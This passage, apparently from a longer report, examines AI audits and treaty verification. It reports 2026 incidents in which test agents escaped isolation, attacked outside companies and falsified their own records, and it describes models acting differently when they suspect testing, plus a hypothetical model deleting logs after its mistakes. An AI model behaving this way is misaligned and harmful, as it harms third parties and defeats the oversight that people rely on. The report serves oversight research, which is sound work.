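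Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire when conditions change, so they propose that auditors review slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, do an extra review after a major release or serious incident, and use software to monitor fast-changing systems continuously. A yearly audit like the one in Illinois falls well short of this. If a finding about a model stays accurate for four weeks, a yearly audit is up to date for about 8 per cent of the year.

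Finally, they call for an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that has inspected American accounting firms since Enron. It would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard contracts so that companies couldn't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait a set period before moving between auditing and industry. The December deadlines don't cover any of these measures.

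### Tests that reached the outside world

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that studies advanced AI systems and that OpenAI had invited to investigate.

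METR published its findings on 26 August. OpenAI had already described the incident at a security conference and released its own technical report the same week, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

Other developers had similar incidents. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access, Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta confirmed a case in August, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). In September, The Indian Express reported a case at Google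 in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), and OpenAI reported six more incidents of its own.

The incidents exposed failures in the developers' own testing, which outsiders had trusted to be contained. They did not prove any audit opinion false, because no outside auditor had vouched for these test environments. Once four leading developers had reported the same kind of failure within about two months, it was reasonable to suspect a common cause and to ask whether everyone else who runs such tests had the same problem. METR (2026) announced on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

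The response to the incidents was closer to the IAEA's experience after Iraq than to UNSCOM's, because the developers offered outsiders more access. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer embed outside evaluators among its staff. OpenAI published a voluntary playbook for reporting incidents that included a role for third-party auditors in complex cases, and the White House accord followed at the end of the month. The incidents don't fully explain these steps, since Amodei mainly wanted outsiders to be able to verify a slowdown in AI development.

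Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that a White House official was content to leave the details to the companies, which have the most expertise. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, welcomed what the companies were doing but told Curi it was "only based on their goodwill".

Regulators took longer. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research and therefore doesn't cover such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If those lawyers are right, the Commission could fine a company over a product but not over the tests that harmed outsiders.

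### Access on the company's terms

The Hugging Face investigation provides the most detailed record so far of what an outside check depends on. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI set the dates they could examine. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes, and a later break-in by agents into its infrastructure.

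OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which record what each agent did and how it reasoned. Its staff had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted that the set was incomplete, OpenAI provided a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, which it selected with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

METR then checked the new set by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that it had a bit over 90 per cent of the relevant activity. With a sample of 100, that estimate is accurate to within about six percentage points. The check compared two sets of OpenAI's records, so it could not reveal activity missing from both.

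The agents also threatened the evidence, because some had looked for ways to alter their own records. METR found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, all of them small and easy to spot. By 19 July agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that held the messages, and OpenAI did not copy the messages until the next day. METR thought it unlikely that agents had changed them much but could not rule it out. Fox-IT similarly could not rule out changes to DigiNotar's logs.

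METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents and restricted researchers' access to it. A commenter on the forum version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American officials get after a plane crash.

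Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people. He thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. METR talked to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but such conversations may become harder. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety employees, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact.

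Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their former colleagues were now afraid to work in ways that OpenAI used to encourage, including with outside safety groups. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* reported that OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust". Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI answered the letter with an internal memo and a public statement. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. But if employees do become afraid to talk, auditors will lose access even if their contracts don't change.

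### Payment in money and in kind

METR did not charge OpenAI for the investigation. It is funded mainly by donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and turns down donations from frontier companies' employees. It does accept free use of the companies' models, and it used roughly $400,000 worth during the Hugging Face investigation. METR says it could not have done the work in the time available without this. A company that disliked a report could put pressure on METR by giving it less free use next time.

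Even an auditor that refuses money usually wants the company to invite it back. METR wrote that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that it had worried about discouraging them from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. This worry affected "judgment calls" while it was drafting and negotiating redactions, although it stood by its conclusions. Other auditors are likely to feel the same pressure, whether or not they mention it.

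Auditors hired under the accord will presumably be paid by the companies they examine, which adds a financial reason for leniency. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay them. The central fund in Gujarat is one model, but nobody has set up anything similar for AI.

### A small circle of experts

Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. A lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety expert who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just moved to METR. Critics also point to the evaluators' ties with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been concerned about AI.

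METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. This reply answers the most direct objection, but not the broader one that evaluators and developers belong to the same social circle. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The blogger SE Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

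AI companies and safety officials answer that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well suited to evaluating one. Chiodo's demands would make recruitment even harder, because he thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Companies also worry that an auditor who moves to a competitor might take their secrets along. Iraq made a more serious version of this complaint about UNSCOM.

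Several evaluators belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also thinks the standard is too lenient about family and friends, and that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The forum could close most of these gaps by asking more questions and barring more people. Bak-Coleman also objects that evaluators may go easy on a company to keep their access, and the forum can't do much about that as long as companies decide whom to let in.

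### What readers may not see

OpenAI and Anthropic both kept the right to remove non-public information from METR's reports. As a safeguard, METR may tell readers whether the missing material was important to its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that there were no important redactions beyond those it notes. The Hugging Face report includes a similar statement, although OpenAI limited METR to thirty word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private version.

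Anthropic removed much more from a METR report in November. In October it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster.

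The chair of a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic to explain. In a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland refused to give the committee the full report but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

The November report leaves out the evidence that might change a sceptic's mind, so readers can learn a lot from it only if they already trust METR. METR does list what it could and couldn't discuss, which shows readers where the gaps are. The evidence still exists, so a second auditor could use it to check METR's reasoning without making the evidence public. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving complete reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators.

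Amodei says Anthropic may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions will still be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

### Shared tests and shared tools

OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, whose developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be broken in the intended way. METR found that agents given impossible tasks had searched widely for ways to cheat, and that this led to the attack on Hugging Face. Any developer or auditor who uses the same test will face the same faulty tasks.

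METR also used the same AI model as the company it was investigating. Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so METR relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident ran on that model. METR found that its AI assistants often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an assistant did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR did not notice the assistants lying but was not confident that it would have caught them if they had.

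A model from another developer would probably have been a more independent reader. But OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model process its confidential transcripts, unless METR had used one that could run on OpenAI's own computers.

### Models that recognise the examiner

Auditors also need a model to behave for them as it would for anyone else. *User awareness in frontier models*, an August 2026 paper from a team led by the non-profit AI lab Transluce, reported that models behave somewhat differently depending on who the user appears to be. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested two Claude models with 280 user identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. The models received each user's email address and a short note with a name and job, much as they might in Anthropic's coding tool.

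The tasks had nothing to do with the user's identity. Claude predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chances of solving hard problems, graded answers and responded to borderline harmful requests. When the user was a well-known person in AI rather than an ordinary user, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted and 1.5 points less confident of solving the problems. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower out of ten. These average differences are small but very unlikely to be due to chance.

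Some individuals made a larger difference. Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. This was nearly eight standard deviations from the average for ordinary identities, which differed little from one another. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they came from Askell, and 14 points more likely when they came from Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of the AI industry.

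Zhong and colleagues then tried Askell's identity on 24 models from six families. Twenty-two became less confident about their own behaviour, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. None became significantly more confident. The people whose identities have the most effect may differ between models, since Askell ranked only 45th in a full repeat on the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30 per cent of cases, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3 per cent. An auditor who reads a newer model's reasoning will therefore usually find no sign of the effect.

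The study found the strongest effect for AI safety researchers, the people most likely to be auditors. Greenblatt, one of the three Hugging Face investigators, produced one of the two largest overall shifts. But much of the study measured what models said about themselves, which may differ from what they would do, and it doesn't show that models hide dangerous behaviour from people they recognise.

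Auditors could test models under ordinary names, much as the Houston laboratory disguises its planted cases. Zhong and colleagues warn that tests with invented names can miss behaviour that appears only with real, important people, so auditors would need to use both kinds of name. Chiodo wants to sample models when they don't detect that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that sampling ordinary conversations would not reveal new problems before they happen.

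### Should auditors work inside the company?

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It says evaluators should therefore learn as much as its own staff know and report their conclusions. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It is also in early discussions with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked.

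Chiodo expects evaluators with a badge and a desk at the company, who join the Friday drinks, to find it hard to criticise staff who have become almost their friends. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also says auditors mainly need access to people, and it is hard to spend months talking to a company's staff without getting to know them. Rotating the evaluators would help, though each new team would have to learn how the company works.

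METR's record gives some reason to doubt that it is already captured. In May 2026, after reviewing non-public material from Anthropic, METR found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research (METR, 2026). But that review came five months before METR's team began working with employee-like access, so it isn't evidence of how embedding affects evaluators. The November report came only three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement, and capture usually takes longer.

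SE Gyges has a different objection, which would apply even to evaluators with no friends at the company. Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. From 2028 the Illinois law will partly change this by requiring the developers it covers to have an auditor, though they may still be able to replace one they dislike.

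## What one exposed failure would do to AI audits and AI treaties

No treaty yet limits how states train AI, and the six companies in the White House accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors, as Stan reported. So nobody knows how AI audits or treaty verification would survive an exposed failure. The failures of certificate authorities, breath tests and weapons inspectors allow some predictions and suggest changes to make before the first scandal.

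### How states could check an AI treaty

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND and colleagues, covers projects that use thousands of advanced AI chips for several months. A treaty might say, for example, that nobody may widely release a model from such a project before testing whether it helps people build weapons. Each state or company would declare its large data centres and what it ran on them. The verifier would then have to establish four things:

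- The chips did the work that their owner declared.
- That work followed the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- There are no hidden data centres.

A cheat has to defeat only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If three of them would each catch 90 per cent of violations and the fourth only 30 per cent, a careful cheat has about a 30 per cent chance of being caught.

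Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle carry out all four checks.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | AI chips sign records of what they run | Researchers have often broken such features |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy some of the data passing between chips | The best versions need redesigned equipment |
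| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how hard the chips worked, and trusted computers rerun samples | Small violations can hide in the measurement error |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations in confidence | Staff may be loyal or afraid |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies and intercepted messages | Other states can't easily check the results |

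The last three need little new technology. They work because large AI projects involve many people who might talk, although automation may reduce how many people are needed. Google listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini model. Engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the equipment for the first three.

Computing is unusually hard to inspect. A person in the same room as a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is doing without special tools, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025) points out. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a way for states to check one another's computations without seeing them:

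1. While a data centre works, its hardware produces "commitments" to the code and data. These are short strings, like the hashes in certificate logs, that fix the contents without revealing them.
2. The operator later sends the real code and data to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the files match the commitments.
4. The same computers run the verifier's tests on the files, and only the results leave the building.

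The verifier can keep its tests secret too, so the operator can't prepare for them. Harack and colleagues think states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons.

The commitments could come from security features in the AI chips or from new networking equipment. A state could use both, and because they have different "roots of trust", one could still work if the other failed. But both depend on the neutral data centre, so a break-in there would undermine both. The network taps and sensors in Baker's scheme could likewise rely on the same trusted computers to analyse their data.

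Miles Brundage, the lead author of the plan for AI audits, also contributed to the other proposal, so the two proposals' broad agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected teams would be.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

In early 1963 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay in the security magazine War on the Rocks, argues that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, not seismology. The two governments never settled the difference, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

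Daley expects the same argument over AI, with the added complication that monitoring a state's compliance with a training limit also reveals how quickly it can gather computing power and which sites do military work. A state that fears spying will hand over less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the treaty in the rival state can then demand more intrusive checks, which make the first state more afraid of spying. Better AI analysis speeds up this cycle because it extracts more secrets from the same data. Better detection can therefore leave fewer terms that both sides would accept.

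Daley's remedy is "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can confirm what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. The neutral data centre is an attempt to provide this, though Daley calls it conjecture that such a system could withstand a hostile state. An exposed failure could start the same cycle, since the obvious response to a missed violation is to demand more access. Iraq had to admit inspectors almost everywhere after its secret programme was discovered, but it had just lost a war, and the United States and China could refuse such a demand.

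The four failures below are hypothetical. Predictions without a named source are inferences from earlier scandals in other fields.

### Hypothetical 1: an auditor softens a finding

Suppose a firm audits three AI developers and discovers that a single employee could copy one developer's most powerful model without setting off an alarm. That developer objects to the draft report, and the published version says only that access controls "have room for improvement". Eight months later, somebody leaks the draft.

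The published report loses its value at once. People then doubt the firm's reports on its other two clients, because it had the same reason to please them. To a lesser extent, they also doubt every other auditor that is chosen and paid by its clients. The evidence behind these reports may still be sound, since the firm lied only about its conclusions.

A second auditor could reach a new conclusion from the old evidence if anybody had kept it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) mentions no duty in the accord to preserve an auditor's drafts or data. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a moral obligation gives nobody the power to disqualify the audit firm. The developer could dismiss the firm, but has just benefited from its leniency. Customers and insurers could disregard the firm's report,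 but they would then have no audit. The firm would probably lose clients slowly, as EY did after Wirecard, and its replacements would face the same pressure to be lenient.

The damage would be smaller if auditors had to publicly log a fingerprint of each draft and its test data before showing the draft to the client. Clients could still correct factual mistakes, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, but the auditor could not later pass off a softened version as the original.

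Suppose the firm had issued 400 findings in the previous year. A second auditor could check a random 60 against the stored evidence. If all 60 held up, relying parties could be about 95 per cent confident that the firm had softened fewer than 5 per cent of its findings. Meanwhile, an accreditation body could bar the firm from new work. If findings expired after six months, other auditors would replace all the doubtful ones within that time, and customers would not have to discard all the firm's findings on the day of the leak.

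If auditors had to report their own errors by a deadline, as New York requires of developers for safety incidents, the eight months of silence would itself be an offence.

Planted faults might expose an auditor who softens a finding before writing it down, which a log can't do. A few trusted employees could leave a harmless weakness in the developer's systems, and the accreditation body could check whether the auditor reported it. Very few of the developer's staff should know about the test, because the developer would be tempted to warn the auditor.

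### Hypothetical 2: a cleared model behaves differently in use

Suppose three auditors clear a model after testing it on the same set of simulated office tasks. Six weeks after its release, a hospital notices that the model deletes log entries whenever it makes a mistake, which it never did in the tests. Researchers conclude that the model could tell the simulated tasks from real ones.

The evidence that this could happen is mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a study of AI models controlling simulated robots, examined what the models wrote while reasoning about dangerous tasks. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24 per cent of cases where it suspected a test and in 39 per cent of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference, a test that the model always recognised would measure a rate of 24 per cent when the true rate was 39. But the study found no systematic effect of suspicion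 on outcomes. In one case the model wrote that refusing might be the "correct" answer in a test, decided that the testers probably wanted the task done, and did it.

All three clearances would become unreliable because they depend on one method, and so would other models' clearances based on similar tests. Results that showed danger would mostly still hold, since a model that misbehaves when it knows people are watching is unlikely to behave better in private. Findings about the developer's security or management would also still hold. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) offers a framework for sorting results this way, which limits safety claims to those that remain true when a model acts differently in tests and in use.

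Auditors who wanted to repeat the tests would need the version of the model they originally tested, and at present the developer decides whether to keep it. Even the same version can give different answers the second time. Baker and colleagues trace this to deliberate randomness, to the way some models process several users' requests together, and to rounding errors that depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. They think developers could make the answers repeatable by recording the random numbers and the grouping of requests, and by using whole-number arithmetic.

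The developer could withdraw the model, and the European Commission could restrict its sale. Customers could change suppliers, but competing models would have passed the same kind of test, so switching would help much less than replacing a DigiNotar certificate did. Many customers would probably keep using these models but stop treating clearances as evidence. They would still have the protections that don't depend on a model's honesty in tests, such as limits on what it can access.

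If the auditors had used different methods, one of them might have caught the fault before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that models showed signs of believing they were being tested roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in real use. In simulations of ordinary use, the rate was much closer to the real one. Britain's AI Security Institute took a similar approach in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), comparing its tests with records of its staff's work with an AI coding tool.

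It would also help if a clearance lapsed when the model turned out to suspect a test much more often during the audit than in ordinary use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, already makes this comparison by counting how often the model says it is being tested. The count misses models that react to a tester without saying so, as newer ones did in the Transluce study.

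Testing auditors on planted faults would show how much confidence a clearance deserves. Suppose developers secretly trained 20 copies of a model to misbehave when they seemed to be unobserved, and the auditors caught 12. If the auditors then cleared another model, someone who had put the chance of such a fault in it at 10 per cent should lower that estimate only to about 4 per cent. This assumes that natural faults are about as hard to find as planted ones, which nobody can be sure of.

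The hospital could protect its own records too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tamper-evident logs of an AI agent's actions, tool use and reasoning, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. If the hospital had kept such a log where the model could not reach it, the log would have shown the first deletion.

### Hypothetical 3: chip signatures turn out to be forgeable

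Two states have a treaty on AI training, and each accepts signed statements from the other's AI chips about what they ran. Researchers then show that the owner of one common type of chip can make it sign a false statement.

An exposed failure would not astonish specialists. Baker and colleagues describe several cases in which lone researchers with small budgets defeated the security features of leading companies' chips. They also cite a count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of confidential computing. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) warns that companies designed the existing technology for commercial use, not to resist a great power.

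Statements from that type of chip can no longer be trusted, including old ones, because nobody knows who first found the flaw or when. Forged statements look identical to real ones, as with DigiNotar's certificates.

Today, without a treaty, the damage would be mainly commercial. Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have demonstrated the use of confidential computing to let organisations run agreed tests on one another's private data, according to Harack. If the flaw affected the chips they used, evaluators would again have to rely on the developer's word. Anyone who checks the signatures could stop accepting them immediately, but restoring assurance would be slow, because a software update can repair some flaws but usually not one in the chip itself. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.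 If a treaty relied only on these signatures, its members would have little more than satellites and spies to check compliance.

If sensors and network taps were already in place, the two states would have a second set of records from devices the forger didn't control. They could compare old chip statements with stored power readings and rerun random samples of the declared work.

The states could estimate how much less they were able to verify. Suppose the sensors account for a site's computing to within 5 per cent. At a site with 100,000 chips, the work of 5,000 could go unnoticed. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, those 5,000 would perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations in a month. The states could no longer enforce a limit of 10²⁴ operations on a single training run, but exceeding a limit of 10²⁶ with the unnoticed chips would take more than a year and a half.

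A tamper-evident log would provide only limited protection. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a system in which secure hardware signs a record of which AI model judged a grant application and under what instructions, and a log like those used for web certificates stores the record. If the signature was false from the start, the log would only preserve the forgery. The entry dates would still be useful if the chip's maker could show that a particular software update introduced the flaw.

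A reporting deadline could require chip makers to disclose such a flaw quickly. It would have less effect on an intelligence agency, which might prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it.

### Hypothetical 4: a government alleges a hidden training run

One government's satellites photograph new cooling equipment on a warehouse in a rival country, and a defector says the building is full of AI chips. The warehouse draws about 8 megawatts, enough for roughly 8,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick for AI computing power. The rival says it is a cryptocurrency mine.

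The warehouse is in the range where satellite detection becomes unreliable. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can usually find AI data centres of 10 megawatts or more if nobody is hiding them, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. In the single study behind that figure, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The paper does not rule out that a determined effort could hide a site with the power of 100,000 H100s.

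Under present arrangements, no verifier has cleared the rival country, so there is no official finding to discredit. Outsiders cannot recheck the claim because the rival need not admit inspectors. Each government would probably keep its original view, as in the dispute over Lop Nur, and the accuser might speed up its own AI programme. Both would still have spies and satellites, but any treaty talks could collapse.

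A treaty could reduce the risk by setting its limits to match what monitors can detect. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a fixed total, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At the same speed per chip as before, a hidden site would break those limits in very different times:

| Limit on one training run | 10,000 hidden chips | 100,000 hidden chips |
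|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 8 years | 10 months |

The lowest limit would give governments reason to suspect every large warehouse. Under the highest limit, a site small enough to escape detection by satellite would need eight years or more, and both sides could agree beforehand to ignore buildings like this one. They would have to revise the agreement regularly, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing.

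Governments could also agree on how many false alarms to expect. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) plans a fleet of spacecraft to check whether satellites carry nuclear warheads. The design has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a single warhead. It would flag about one innocent satellite in 1,000, or about ten in all, which a spacecraft would then inspect more closely. A first alarm would not be an accusation, because everyone would have expected a few. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply that the world has between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres of 1 megawatt or more. A search with the same false-alarm rate would flag between one and 30 innocent ones.

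For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest responses of increasing severity. The verifier would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site more closely, then use methods the treaty normally forbids. In an extreme case it could demand a temporary shutdown, and other states could impose part of a penalty. The early steps would have to be quick, since 8,000 chips would finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in 36 days. Daley notes that a regime provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a banned run only after somebody has trained and copied the model.

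If inspectors found AI chips in the warehouse, the rival's claim to have no hidden sites would be disproved. The checks on its declared data centres could still be valid, as the IAEA's accounts of Iraq's declared uranium were. If inspectors found a cryptocurrency mine, the accuser's next allegation would be less credible. The rival might also refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation, which would give other governments clearer grounds to act than a photograph of cooling equipment.

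### Objections

Stored models and logs are valuable to thieves. A thief may be able to use an old model without safeguards, and records of its use can contain medical details or state secrets. Cost is a smaller problem. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data would add only about 0.01 per cent to the cost of running a large model.

They suggest letting customers keep their own data, deleting records after a few days if nothing looks wrong, or storing only a random sample. The verifier could choose the sample from a list of hashes without seeing the contents, and the developer could not pick flattering records. But in the first hypothetical the leak came after eight months, so quick deletion would have made a recheck impossible. A reasonable compromise is to keep hashes for years, and models and test data until the last clearance based on them expires. A developer has to guard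 a model while it is in use anyway, so most of the extra risk comes from retired versions. If a retired version is too dangerous to store, its clearance should end when the developer deletes it.

Critics might also say that limiting the damage protects bad auditors. If the only consequence of softening a finding is that one report is discarded, a firm can profit from leniency. Suppose a softened finding wins the firm a $2 million contract and has a 10 per cent chance of being discovered. The penalty then has to exceed $20 million to deter a firm that cares only about money. This is a good argument for harsh penalties on auditors, but not for discarding their sound verdicts. Chrome stopped accepting Entrust's new certificates but still accepted its old ones, and an accreditation body could treat an audit firm the same way. It might hesitate if only two or three firms could do the work, so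 the number of auditors has to grow first, or each firm's market share needs a cap.

A catastrophe would leave no chance to recheck anything. If a cleared model helped somebody start a pandemic, better records would help investigators but not the victims. This limits what any of these designs can achieve. Planted faults and expiry dates can reveal a weak clearance before a disaster, but they can't make testing precise enough for the worst risks. If one disastrous act in a million uses would be too many, auditors would need about three million realistic trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was lower. For such risks, a failed test is a good reason to stop a release, but before releasing a model that passes, the developer would still need safeguards that work even if the clearance is wrong.

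Finally, rival states may refuse to share the data. Harack replies that they would not have to, because one side can run an agreed program on its own secret data and prove to the other that the result is genuine. Unlike a human inspector, the program retains nothing else from the data. That reply is convincing for commercial secrets, but for military ones it depends on hardware that could withstand attacks by a great power, which doesn't exist yet. Even yes-or-no answers can reveal something if a state has to give them every week, because their pattern may show how often it trains new models.

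States could still begin with joint tests that involve no secrets. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that governments later built into the monitoring system for the 1996 nuclear test ban. AI is changing too fast for a 20-year programme, so Daley proposes short rounds of tests, perhaps unofficial at first. Engineers from both sides could try to cheat a monitoring system on ordinary commercial models and publish how often they succeeded before either government had a treaty to defend.
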